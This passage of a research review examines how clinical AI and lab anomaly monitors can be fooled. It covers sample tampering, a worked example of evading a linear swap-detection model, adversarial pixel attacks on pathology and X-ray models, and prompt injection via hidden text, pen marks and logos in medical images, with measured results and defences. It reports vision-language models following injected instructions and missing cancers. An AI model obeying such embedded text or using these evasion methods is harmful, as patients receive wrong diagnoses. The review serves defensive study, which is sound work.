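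*Des chambres froides de l’Établissement français du sang victimes d’une cyberattaque* (Le Courrier du Vietnam, 2026) cites a report in Le Canard Enchaîné that cold rooms at the French blood service (EFS), normally kept at −30 °C, had been set to 110 °C in a cyberattack. EFS's own alarms revealed the problem, and staff regained control of the equipment or moved the stock. EFS said that it lost no blood products and that no samples were damaged.

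The alarms worked independently of the supplier's system, and EFS's deputy director credited that independence for the fast response. It would matter for a machine-learning monitor too, because if the monitor took its temperature readings from the system under attack, the attacker might be able to send it normal values while the samples thawed.

Later that month, a suspected ransomware attack forced the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to postpone operations and suspend some cancer treatments. Investigators were examining whether the attackers had entered through an IT supplier (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). A hospital's own security may therefore offer limited protection if its suppliers are easier to attack.

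### Whether AI agents lower the skill required

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can carry out a series of steps, such as running software and responding to the results. Agents would make little difference to a patient who swaps a specimen or an insider who already has a login. They could matter more for attacks that require breaking into a network or finding a weakness in an analyser.

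*Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* offers some indirect evidence. The study used a language model to combine lists of a device's software components with the manufacturer's security information. The model linked separate weaknesses into possible multi-step attacks and suggested ways to prevent them. The method is meant for defenders, but attackers could use the same kind of analysis. They would need documents that hospitals often lack, and exploiting a possible route into a device is harder than finding one.

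The French incidents don't show whether agents have made attacks on health care easier. Early reports said investigators were still working out how the cold-room attack had happened, and nobody had identified the attackers in Guadeloupe. A better test would give beginners a replica of a hospital network and compare how far they got with and without an agent. Even a very capable agent would need access, and for an analyser with no outside connection, that could require help from someone in the building.

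## Can altered samples or altered numbers get past a model?

People facing drug tests have long tampered with their samples, and laboratories routinely check for it. Drug testing therefore offers better evidence about deliberate tampering than hospital blood testing, where researchers have mostly studied accidental alteration.

### Tampering in drug tests

A person who wants a negative drug test can dilute the urine, replace it, or add a chemical that destroys the drug or disrupts the test (Wissenbach and Steuer, 2023, *Advances in testing for sample manipulation in clinical and forensic toxicology*). Dilution works because laboratories report a drug only above a set concentration. The analyser measures the diluted urine correctly, so checking the analyser won't reveal the dilution.

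Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product normally present in human urine. US rules class urine with 2 to 20 mg/dL of creatinine as diluted and urine with less as substituted, according to *Semi-Quantitative On-Site Microfluidic Assay to Detect 11-Nor-9-carboxy-delta 9-Tetrahydrocannabinol (THC-COOH) in Urine*. Wissenbach and Steuer cite a study of more than 21,000 samples in which such checks found tampering in about 1.0% of workplace samples and 3.8% of samples from court cases. Dilution was the most common method. These figures include only detected tampering, so the true rates may be higher.

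Added chemicals are harder to find. Many laboratories use test strips that change colour when they react with particular substances, but in one study the strips indicated tampering in only 5 of 13 treated samples.

In *Interpretable machine learning model to detect chemically adulterated urine samples*, Streun and colleagues (2021) looked for broader traces of chemical treatment. They added one of five chemicals, or water as a control, to real urine and analysed 702 samples by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Each sample produced 33,448 values. A neural network trained on 500 of the samples correctly classified 95.4% of the other 202. In cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, its sensitivity was 88.9% and its specificity 92.0%.

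The model's positive predictive value (PPV) in cross-validation was 91.9%, but about half of those samples contained an added chemical. If only 1% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 10%. Other laboratories also can't use the model yet. Wissenbach and Steuer explain that nobody has identified the molecules behind the values it relies on, so another laboratory wouldn't know what to measure.

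### When the opponent adapts

Streun's team trained and tested the model on the same five chemicals. The 95.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would detect a new chemical, or catch a person who tried several treatments and kept the one it missed.

Researchers had proposed uric acid as a marker to distinguish real urine from synthetic because nearly everyone excretes it. But they found it in four of eight commercial synthetic products in one study and eight of ten in another. Wissenbach and Steuer see this as an example of how manufacturers may adapt to published markers, although some products may have contained uric acid for other reasons. They recommend markers that would be expensive or complicated to copy.

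Checking many markers together should also help. *New Approaches To Identify Urine and Hair Adulteration Attempts in Forensic Toxicology* points out that a manufacturer could add a single protein to synthetic urine and pass a check on total protein. An analysis of all the proteins would still reveal the fake, because real urine contains a much more complex mixture of them.

*Identification of Synthetic Urine* (Hülsemann, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared several chemical tests, none based on machine learning. In a blinded set of 43 real and eight synthetic samples, every method identified all eight synthetic ones. The researchers then mixed the synthetic products with real urine. A standard steroid test, which had easily detected the pure products, would have flagged none of the mixtures. Another method, which looks for ten natural molecules and for known ingredients of synthetic products,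 missed four of the eight half-and-half mixtures.

The best method for detecting the mixtures found seven of the eight half-and-half ones. It measured isotopes, heavier and lighter forms of the same element, whose proportions differ between industrially made chemicals and the human body. A manufacturer would probably find it harder to disguise where the ingredients came from than to disguise a missing molecule. The other tests' perfect results on pure synthetic urine did not predict how well they would detect the mixtures, a slightly different form of cheating.

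### Swapped urine in sport

Some athletes have replaced their urine with another person's. This is a deliberate version of wrong blood in tube (WBIT), and anti-doping researchers detect it similarly, by comparing the new sample with the athlete's earlier ones. Rahman, Abdel Khaliq and colleagues (2024), in *SACNN*, trained a neural network on 50,450 clean steroid profiles and simulated a swap in half of them. They set the specificity near 99% because each alert leads to a DNA test. They estimate that testing the DNA of every sample would cost more than $300 million a year.

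The team also trained the network on adversarial examples, inputs that an algorithm had altered to make the network fail. This can make a model more robust to the kind of alteration used in training, but it doesn't show how the finished model would do against someone who studied it for new weaknesses.

An athlete can also avoid a mismatch by handing in their own clean urine from before they started doping, since it fits their profile. Investigators found that a Russian athlete had done this at the 2014 Paralympics in Sochi, and he lost a gold and two silver medals.

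In *Detection of sample swapping in anti-doping investigations using machine learning*, Rahman, Piper and colleagues (2026) looked for samples that match too well. Steroid levels vary a little from one occasion to the next, so two almost identical profiles may come from the same urine. The researchers trained a network on 110,306 pairs of profiles. In half, the second profile was a copy of the first with random changes of up to 15% to imitate measurement error. In the other half, the two profiles came from different athletes. They tested the network on simulated pairs and on real urine that a laboratory had analysed twice, and it was more accurate than the simpler methods they tried.

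Searching a large archive this way could produce many false matches. If a method wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 1,000, comparing a single new sample with all 67,651 profiles in the study's data would produce about 68 false matches.

Hospital WBIT models have the same weakness as the older anti-doping checks, because they raise an alert when a patient's results change too much. If someone copied last week's blood count into today's record, the results would show no change, and the model would probably give them a very low score. A separate check for suspiciously similar results could catch this.

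### How small a change can remove an alert

Evasion means altering an input so that a model already in use gives the wrong output. The simplest model to evade is a linear one, which calculates its score by multiplying each input value by a fixed weight and adding the results.

Suppose a WBIT model uses the changes in three blood values since the patient's last sample. It divides each change by its usual standard deviation to put them on the same scale, then weights them 2, 1 and 2. One sample scores 1.5 above the alert threshold.

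An attacker could remove the alert by reducing the first difference by 0.75 standard deviations, because 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. But a smaller overall shift will do if the attacker spreads it across all three values in proportion to their weights. Reducing them by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 of a standard deviation lowers the score by

2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.5

The total length of this shift, measured as a straight line through the three values, is

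1.5 / √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 standard deviations

This shift brings the score down to the threshold, and a slightly larger one takes it below. None of the three values has moved by more than a third of its usual variation, so someone reading the report would be unlikely to notice. A swap that scored 15 above the threshold would need a shift ten times as large, which would be much harder to hide.

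The attacker needs the weights to calculate this shift, and most of the models described earlier have no fixed weights. A random forest's score stays the same until a value crosses a dividing line in one of its decision trees, and then it jumps, so a small change may do nothing and a slightly larger one may raise the score instead of lowering it. A neural network's score changes smoothly, but the best direction in which to shift the values differs from one sample to the next.

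An attacker therefore has to change a value, check the new score and keep the changes that help. This search requires either a copy of the model or many chances to query it. A hospital could slow the search by hiding exact scores and limiting how often anyone can resubmit a result.

### Values that have to agree

The linear example treats the three values as independent, but many blood values are linked. The average red cell size (MCV) follows from the haematocrit, the percentage of the blood's volume that red cells fill, and from the number of cells:

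MCV (fL) = haematocrit (%) × 10 / red cell count (10¹² per litre)

With a haematocrit of 42% and a red cell count of 4.67, the MCV is 90 femtolitres (fL). If someone changes only the haematocrit to 30%, the formula gives 64 fL while the report still shows 90. Analysers usually measure two of these values and calculate the third, so the three values agree in an unaltered report, apart from rounding. A simple rule could flag the mismatch without machine learning.

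An attacker who can change all the linked values can get past this rule. Lowering the red cell count to 3.33 brings the calculated MCV back to 90. The attacker would also have to lower the haemoglobin, because red cells can hold only so much of it. If it stayed at 14 g/dL, each decilitre of red cells would contain about 47 g of haemoglobin, compared with a normal range of about 32 to 36 g. At 10 g/dL, each decilitre would contain about 33 g, and the report would look like that of a patient with anaemia.

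The rule then can't detect the change, because the attacker controls every number it uses. Other evidence may still reveal the change, such as a haemoglobin of 14 the day before or a copy of the original results kept by the analyser. A consistency check is therefore most useful when at least one of the linked values comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

A model can also include more complicated links. Rahman and colleagues (2023) built a network that includes the steps by which the body turns one steroid into another, and used it to detect swapped urine. An attacker would have to imitate these relationships as well as each steroid level. But neither approach stops someone who swaps whole samples, because another patient's blood follows the same physiology.

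### Attacks on health-record models

Researchers have tested evasion more thoroughly on models that predict a patient's future from the health record. Their inputs are mostly codes for diagnoses and drugs. An attacker could change a blood value slightly, but has to add, remove or replace a code.

The Longitudinal Adversarial Attack, an early method published by An and colleagues in 2019, looks for the entries that most affect the prediction and changes as few as possible, avoiding those an expert would easily notice. Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, later tried it on a model that predicts whether patients will die. The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%.

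*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked survival models, which estimate how long it will be until a patient has a particular event, in this case acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A hospital might use such a model to decide which patients need attention first.

The attack tries changes to the codes in a patient's record and checks how each affects the prediction. It favours changes that have a large effect but leave the record looking similar, and stops when it reaches its target or when any further change would make the record too different. Each new code must be medically related to an existing one and often occur alongside it in other patients. This prevents implausible combinations, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes in the same person.

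The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 3,549 patients, the index for one model, DeepSurv, fell from 0.69 to 0.06, so the model ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Random changes reduced the index only to 0.56.

These results show that the models are easy to mislead under conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker didn't need to see inside the model, but did need its predictions for many altered versions of each record. The researchers also altered the records of the whole group of patients and decided whose risk to raise or lower using the patients' actual outcomes, which a real attacker would have to guess. When the test included only patients known to have developed kidney injury, DeepSurv's index fell much less, from 0.55 to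 0.41.

It is also doubtful that the changes would get past a doctor. A neural network judged how similar the records were, and the diagnosis the attack added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was a heart attack, which a doctor treating the patient would probably question. If an insurer's or hospital's software processed the record without anyone reading it, the added diagnosis might go unnoticed.

SurvAttack doesn't alter laboratory values, so it provides only indirect evidence about blood-test models. Blood values are easier to change gradually, but because they are linked to each other, fewer changes may look believable.

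### Detecting an altered record

Watson and Al Moubayed also tried to detect the altered records. Their method uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A few changed codes may look ordinary in the record but alter which inputs the model relies on. They calculated SHAP values for genuine and altered records and trained a small neural network to tell the two apart.

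The detector was 77% accurate on records from a Boston hospital and 81% accurate on a Chinese dataset. These figures cover genuine and altered records together, so they aren't the share of attacks it caught. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 77%, and one record in 1,000 had been altered, only about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct.

The researchers had also trained the detector on examples of the same attack it later had to find. They based another version on the SHAP patterns of genuine data. This version might recognise unfamiliar attacks, but they tested it against a new attack only on chest X-rays.

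None of the attacks in these experiments took the detector into account. An attacker who knew about it could look for changes that alter the prediction while keeping the SHAP values close to normal. This might require more changes or be impossible for some records. A test against such an attacker would show how much protection the detector adds.

### Altered messages between laboratory systems

An attacker may be able to change a result as it passes between systems, without touching the sample or the stored record. Many analysers, laboratory systems and patient record systems exchange results in HL7 version 2, a format from the 1980s with no built-in way to confirm who sent a message or whether anyone has changed it. Hospitals can add these checks, but some rely mainly on keeping outsiders off the network.

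In *Pestilential Protocol* (2018), Dameff, Bland and colleagues showed that without it, an attacker can intercept results on their way to the medical record, change them and send them on. They did this in a test set-up built with laboratory equipment, which showed that the attack was technically possible, but not that anyone had used it on patients.

An anomaly model's chance of detecting an altered result depends on where the change happens. If someone alters a potassium result between the analyser and the laboratory information system (LIS), the model receives the false number and can compare it with the patient's other results. If the change happens between the LIS and the patient record, the model has already checked the genuine number and can't detect the change, however accurate it is.

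A message authentication code can protect both connections. The sender calculates this short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, someone has changed the message or it came from a sender without the key. Hospitals can also regularly compare the results in patient records with those stored on the analysers. Neither measure would detect a swapped tube, because the analyser would measure the wrong blood correctly and send those results.

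### Tests that nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have tested deliberate attempts to evade a hospital WBIT model, patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) or a machine-learning autoverification system. The studies described earlier used simulated or real errors, none of which was meant to fool the model.

Testers could start with sample swaps that a WBIT model normally detects. They could then alter the blood counts within realistic limits and record how many swaps went undetected, how far they had to change the values and how many attempts they needed. They could repeat the test with no knowledge of the model, with access to its scores and with a full copy of it.

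Tests should also include sample swaps with no altered numbers, because an insider could choose a patient with very similar blood results. A model that finds 90% of random swaps might find far fewer swaps chosen this way.

PBRTQC would need a different test. In the earlier sodium example, changing a single result by 10 mmol/L would move the average by only 0.5 mmol/L, which is inside the alarm limits of ±1 mmol/L. The test would therefore measure how far someone could shift many results, and how many patients that would affect, before the alarm went off.

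For autoverification, the main measure would be the share of altered results that the software released without review. Testers would also need to record which of the released results were wrong enough to change a patient's treatment. A potassium result altered from 4.1 to 4.3 mmol/L would rarely matter, but one altered from 6.8 to 4.3 could hide an emergency.

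## Can altered images or hidden text change what a model reports?

A standard blood count has nine values, and someone who alters it has to keep each one believable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for pathology tiles, has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a number each for red, green and blue. An attacker can change a model's answer by shifting all of these values by amounts that are hard to see.

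A linear model like the one described earlier shows why. Suppose the weight of each pixel value is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value that has a positive weight by 2, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and lowers all the others by 2. Each change raises the score by 0.002, so changing all 150,528 values raises it by about 301. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by less than 1. Real image models aren't linear, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

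### How an attacker chooses the changes

The fast gradient sign method, a common attack, applies this idea to neural networks:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓL, is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the change. With ε = 5, a pixel value of 120 with a positive gradient becomes 125, and a value of 90 with a negative gradient becomes 85.

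Another method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps every value within ε of its original value.

Both methods leave the tumour or fracture in the image, so a doctor can still find it. Someone could instead change what the image shows, for example by adding a false nodule to a CT scan or erasing a real one. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) mention several early methods for adding or removing signs of disease. They thought attackers were less likely to use these, because the results were hard to control and often looked unrealistic. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so this judgement may be out of date. A convincing edit would be more dangerous in one respect, because it could mislead the radiologist as well as the model.

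### Attacking a model without a copy of it

Only someone with full knowledge of a model can calculate its gradient exactly. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can instead use the gradient of a surrogate, which is another model for the same task. Partial knowledge, such as which published network or public images the developers used, helps the attacker choose a closer surrogate.

Attacks often transfer from the surrogate to the target because the two models have learned similar ways to separate healthy images from diseased ones. If both learned the same task from similar images, their boundaries between the two classes are probably in similar places, so a change that pushes an image across one boundary may push it across the other.

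Bortsova and colleagues measured this with two network designs on three tasks. Their attacker could not query the target model. In the results below, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same images, and no pixel value changed by more than 1% of its full range. The last column shows the results after the researchers moved the same changes to random positions in the image.

| Task | AUC, original images | AUC, altered images | AUC, changes in random positions |
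|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Abnormal findings in chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Cancer in lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so all three models became nearly useless. The last column shows that the damage came from how the changes were arranged and had little to do with their size.

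The researchers split the images for each task into two halves, with no patient in both. The attacks did substantially less damage when the surrogate model was trained on one half and the target model on the other, and less still when the two models also had different network designs.

Pre-training had a more mixed effect. Developers often pre-train a network on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Attacks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays transferred much better when both models had been pre-trained this way, even if their designs differed. For lymph node tissue, where pre-training hadn't improved the models' accuracy, attacks transferred less well between pre-trained models.

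Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers of security-critical systems to avoid relying only on standard networks and public data, and to keep design details private. But a hospital that doesn't know how a model was built will find it harder to judge whether the model suits local patients.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Changing the network design once seemed a good way to defend pathology models against altered images. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared two designs in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image to find features such as edges. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate to one another.

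The researchers trained a convolutional network and a transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. On unaltered images the two performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Altering the images with projected gradient descent (ε = 0.0015), a change far too small for people to see, lowered the convolutional network's AUC to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827.

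On the harder task of telling two types of stomach cancer apart, the same attack reduced the convolutional network's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, meaning that it ranked essentially every pair of cases in the wrong order. The transformer was again significantly more robust.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer had smaller gradients and kept the cancer types further apart in its internal representation of the images. They recommended transformers for large-scale use in pathology. But a much stronger attack, with ε = 0.1, succeeded on about 60% of image tiles whichever network they used. They gave this result little weight because they considered such changes close to the limit of what people can see.

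### One pattern against seven foundation models

Many pathology tools are now built on a foundation model that anyone can download, so an attacker may be able to obtain a tool's base model without access to the tool itself. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven of these models, all vision transformers: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini.

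The researchers used 900 tiles of colon tissue and one model, UNI2-h, to produce a single pattern that they could add to any tile. They allowed it to change each pixel value by at most 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, or 7.8% of the range. The pattern didn't aim for a particular wrong answer. It was meant to corrupt the embedding, the list of numbers that the foundation model passes on to the rest of the tool. The measure was cosine similarity:

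similarity = (f · f′) / (‖f‖ × ‖f′‖)

f is the embedding of the original tile and f′ is the embedding of the altered one. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows, so the researchers searched for the pattern that made it as low as possible.

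They then added the pattern to new tiles and used a simple classifier to sort the embeddings into nine tissue types. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Foundation model | Role in the attack | Accuracy, original tiles | Accuracy, altered tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Used to make the pattern | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | Not used | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Not used | 96.42% | 48.69% |

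The pattern also impaired the other four models, while random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect on all seven. The pattern worked on images from other collections too. On six tumour types from a large public archive, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. On a set of lung and colon images, the accuracy of two convolutional networks fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and from 83.14% to 20.01%, respectively.

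Wang and colleagues think the pattern transfers because all these models learn to detect cell nuclei, whose shape and density matter for diagnosis. Up close, parts of the pattern resemble scattered nuclei. The pattern had less effect on smooth muscle, which has a more even texture.

A pattern made for one image can lower accuracy more but isn't reusable. When the researchers designed a separate pattern for each tile, accuracy fell to zero on those tiles but stayed at 95% on new ones. An attacker who wanted to hide one patient's cancer might prefer this method but would need a copy of the image in advance.

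These results are consistent with the 2022 study. If the two studies used comparable pixel scales, the 2026 attack made changes about 50 times as large as those the transformer had largely withstood, and close in size to the ε = 0.1 attack that had defeated every network. Accounts differ on whether anyone would notice the changes. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but also mention "clear visual perturbations" on the tumour archive. Ghaffari Laleh's team tested observers who didn't know which images had been altered, and found that they began to notice changes at an average of ε = 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for the convolutional network. This suggests that a change of 7.8% could go unnoticed, though a different pattern of changes might be easier to see.

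Sorting tiles by tissue type is also very different from diagnosing a patient, so for a more realistic test the researchers attacked SlideChat, a language model that answers questions about whole slides. They made a new pattern for the image model that SlideChat uses. Accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Accuracy across all the slide tasks fell less, from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues argue that even regulated commercial products could be at risk, but these experiments used research models.

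### The 2026 chest X-ray audit

A smaller change was enough to mislead a model on chest X-rays. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested the convolutional network DenseNet121 on 150 images, 50 each from patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonia and healthy people. Its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2.1% of its range. Accuracy fell most for healthy people, from 78% to 42%, and the model mistook 24 of the 50 for pneumonia patients.

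With so few images, the true accuracy under attack could plausibly be from 54% to 70%. Gabriel and Yusuf gave the attacker full access to the model, which they acknowledge may overstate the real risk. They also trained the model on only 600 images, and it classified all of them correctly by the fifth round of training, so it may have memorised them. A commercial model with far more training data might behave differently.

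Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that ordinary scanner differences and file compression cause changes of a similar size, and that clinical models may therefore already be failing in routine use. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since Bortsova's team and Wang's team both found that random changes as large as their attacks did little harm. Scanner differences can reduce accuracy for other reasons, but Gabriel and Yusuf's experiment doesn't measure that.

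The changes may also be visible, although Gabriel and Yusuf describe them as invisible. In chest X-rays, Bortsova and colleagues could see subtle traces of changes about half as large.

### Whether attackers could get at the images

The usual objection to these experiments is that they give the attacker unrealistic access. Bortsova's results support this objection more strongly for a model with a private design and private training data than for a tool built on a public foundation model. The seven models in the 2026 study had learned from different collections of slides, yet a pattern made with one of them worsened the results of all the others.

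The attacker must also alter the image before the model analyses it. Wang and colleagues list places where this could happen, including the scanner, the archive and the web portals through which hospitals send slides for a second opinion. They also suggest, without demonstrating it, that someone could build a pattern into glass slides or coverslips during manufacture. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on unprotected servers. Anyone could view those images, but altering one and getting it back into a patient's record would be harder.

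In the SlideChat test, the researchers added the pattern to each tile after cutting up the whole slide. Altering a stored slide would be harder, because the attacker would have to predict where the software will cut it or hope that the pattern still works when it doesn't line up with the tiles.

Even an attacker with access might do better to replace the image or edit the report, as in the insurance fraud discussed earlier. A pixel-level attack makes the most sense when a person will look at the image but a model will make the decision.

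### Instructions hidden in images

Language models that accept images can read text in an image, and they receive it together with the user's request. Someone can exploit this without mathematics through prompt injection, which means adding text that the model then follows as if it were an instruction from the user.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. The researchers asked each model to describe the image, but also injected an instruction to call the organ healthy. They placed this instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. In some versions the text was tiny or almost the same colour as its background, so a person could easily overlook it.

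The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that failed to report the cancer:

| Model | Miss rate without injection | Miss rate with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hiding the text didn't make the attack noticeably weaker against GPT-4o or Reka Core. The two Claude models missed fewer cancers when the text had low contrast, possibly because they couldn't read it as well.

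The models also missed many of these cancers without any attack, even though the researchers had chosen images in which the disease was easy to see. A hospital would therefore have had good reason not to rely on these models. Because every image showed cancer, the experiment couldn't test whether injected text would make a model report disease in a healthy patient.

In a later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) did test both directions. They gave four models 100 short clips and asked questions such as whether a polyp or a surgical needle was visible. When false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text that appeared only briefly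 usually reduced accuracy less.

In clips that showed bleeding, a false message that there was none reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. In clips without bleeding, a false report of bleeding reduced its accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 3%. An attacker could therefore use the same method to hide a real anomaly or create false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a final answer. The injected text made these assessments less accurate too. Working through the steps helped Qwen 2.5-VL resist the attack but made GPT-o4-mini-high more vulnerable.

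All the models in both studies date from before 2026. No one seems to have published a medical test of prompt injection on a model released this year, so this evidence doesn't show how current models would perform. Nor does anyone seem to have published a test of how many errors a report checker misses when laboratory or radiology reports contain hidden instructions. The risk is plausible because such a checker reads everything in the report, including text that staff have copied from other hospitals' letters. Researchers could measure it by comparing how many known errors a checker catches with and without hidden instructions in the reports.

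### Pen marks that mislead without an attacker

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to note the stage of a tumour or the number of lymph nodes with cancer. In five German pathology departments, 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and about two thirds of those, or roughly one in eight slides overall, included readable text. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues investigated what happens when such a note is wrong.

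Researchers ran 3,888 tests with Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using slides from 72 cases. In one group of tests, the models had to give the stage of a bowel cancer, count the lymph nodes that contained cancer or identify a mutation in a thyroid cancer. Without a handwritten label, average accuracy on these tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%, respectively. With a correct label, the two Claude models were right every time and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. With a false label, all three models were wrong every time.

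A pathologist's label is usually correct, so it may seem reasonable for a model to rely on it. The researchers therefore tested a much weaker clue, the logo of an invented cancer centre. They put a prostate cancer centre's logo on slides of ovarian cancer, and an ovarian cancer centre's logo on slides of prostate cancer, then asked where the tumour came from. Accuracy was 18% to 43% without a logo, 0% to 9% with the mismatched logo and 90% to 100% with the matching one.

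A tool meant to find errors would catch none if it copied the labels, yet it would look excellent in any test on slides that still carried their original notes. The models in this study rarely detected a conflict, even though they were asked to flag suspicious cases. False labels produced significantly more flags only in the mutation task.

NEJM AI later published the study, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, one of the research centres involved. The models tested were fairly poor at interpreting tissue, and a model that could interpret the slide well might rely less on the label.

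### Defences against altered pixels

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples. One of the anti-doping teams used it. Another defence, robustness tokens, adds learned inputs meant to keep a transformer's embeddings stable. Others have tried blurring the image, or running the model on several shifted and flipped copies and taking a vote among its predictions. In the table, Ghaffari Laleh's figures are AUCs and the others are accuracies.

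| Defence and source | Model or task | Under attack, without and with the defence | Original images, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Convolutional network, kidney cancer | 0.429, 0.932 | 0.960, 0.954 |
| Adversarial training, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Convolutional network, stomach cancer | 0.000, 0.595 | 0.782, 0.754 |
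| Adversarial training, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Transformer, kidney cancer | 0.827, 0.906 | 0.958, 0.938 |
| Robustness tokens, Wang and colleagues | UNI2-h | 12.3%, 14.4% | 97.4%, 97.3% |
| Robustness tokens, Wang and colleagues | Prov-GigaPath | 48.7%, 10.0% | 96.4%, 97.2% |
| Blurring, Gabriel and Yusuf | Chest X-rays | 61.3%, 34.7% | not reported |
| Voting, Gabriel and Yusuf | Chest X-rays | 61.3%, 72.7% | not reported |

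Adversarial training gave the largest improvement and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues warn that developers need to know what kind of attack to expect, and their adversarially trained networks still failed against the strongest attack. Wang's team proposes adversarial training with its own pattern but gives no results for it.

Robustness tokens, a defence, made Prov-GigaPath much more vulnerable to the pattern but slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered tiles. Testing only on unaltered tiles would therefore have missed the added vulnerability.

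Blurring had opposite effects in two studies. In Gabriel and Yusuf's study, blurring the attacked chest X-rays reduced accuracy further, perhaps because it removed details the model needed. They didn't report its effect on original images, so the cause is uncertain. In pathology, a filter that removed fine detail largely restored the models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues then designed a new pattern that accounted for the filter, and accuracy dropped again in all seven models. The filter also blurs the tissue, which they consider unacceptable for diagnosis.

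Their more promising defence is a separate network that looks for the pattern. The larger of two versions detected 99.78% of altered images and wrongly flagged 0.48% of clean ones. On a clean slide with 40,000 tiles, it would flag about 190 by mistake. If someone altered the whole slide, it would flag nearly every tile, which would be easy to notice. But if an attacker altered only 20 tiles that contained cancer, the total would rise to about 210, which could easily be chance. The detector had also learned from patterns of this type, and an attacker could try to design one that it misses, as the researchers did with the filter.

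When the detector raises an alarm, the laboratory can scan the glass slide again. If the new image is clean, the digital copy was probably altered. If the alarm returns, staff can scan a reference slide to find out whether the problem is in the scanner or in the patient's slide. This check is useful because the glass slide is independent of the hospital's network, and it takes little scanner time if alarms are rare.

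### Keeping instructions apart from data

Telling a model to ignore misleading text has mostly failed. In the pen-mark study, the researchers told all three models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, but their accuracy with misleading labels stayed at or below 6.5%. In Clusmann and colleagues' cancer-image study, a prompt that stressed ethical behaviour reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't significantly help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation didn't protect those three either.

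A stronger approach would separate the hospital's instructions from the material the model examines. Clusmann and colleagues suggested enforcing a stricter prompt structure but did not measure how well it works. Current models process both with the same network, so labelling the material as data doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it that way.

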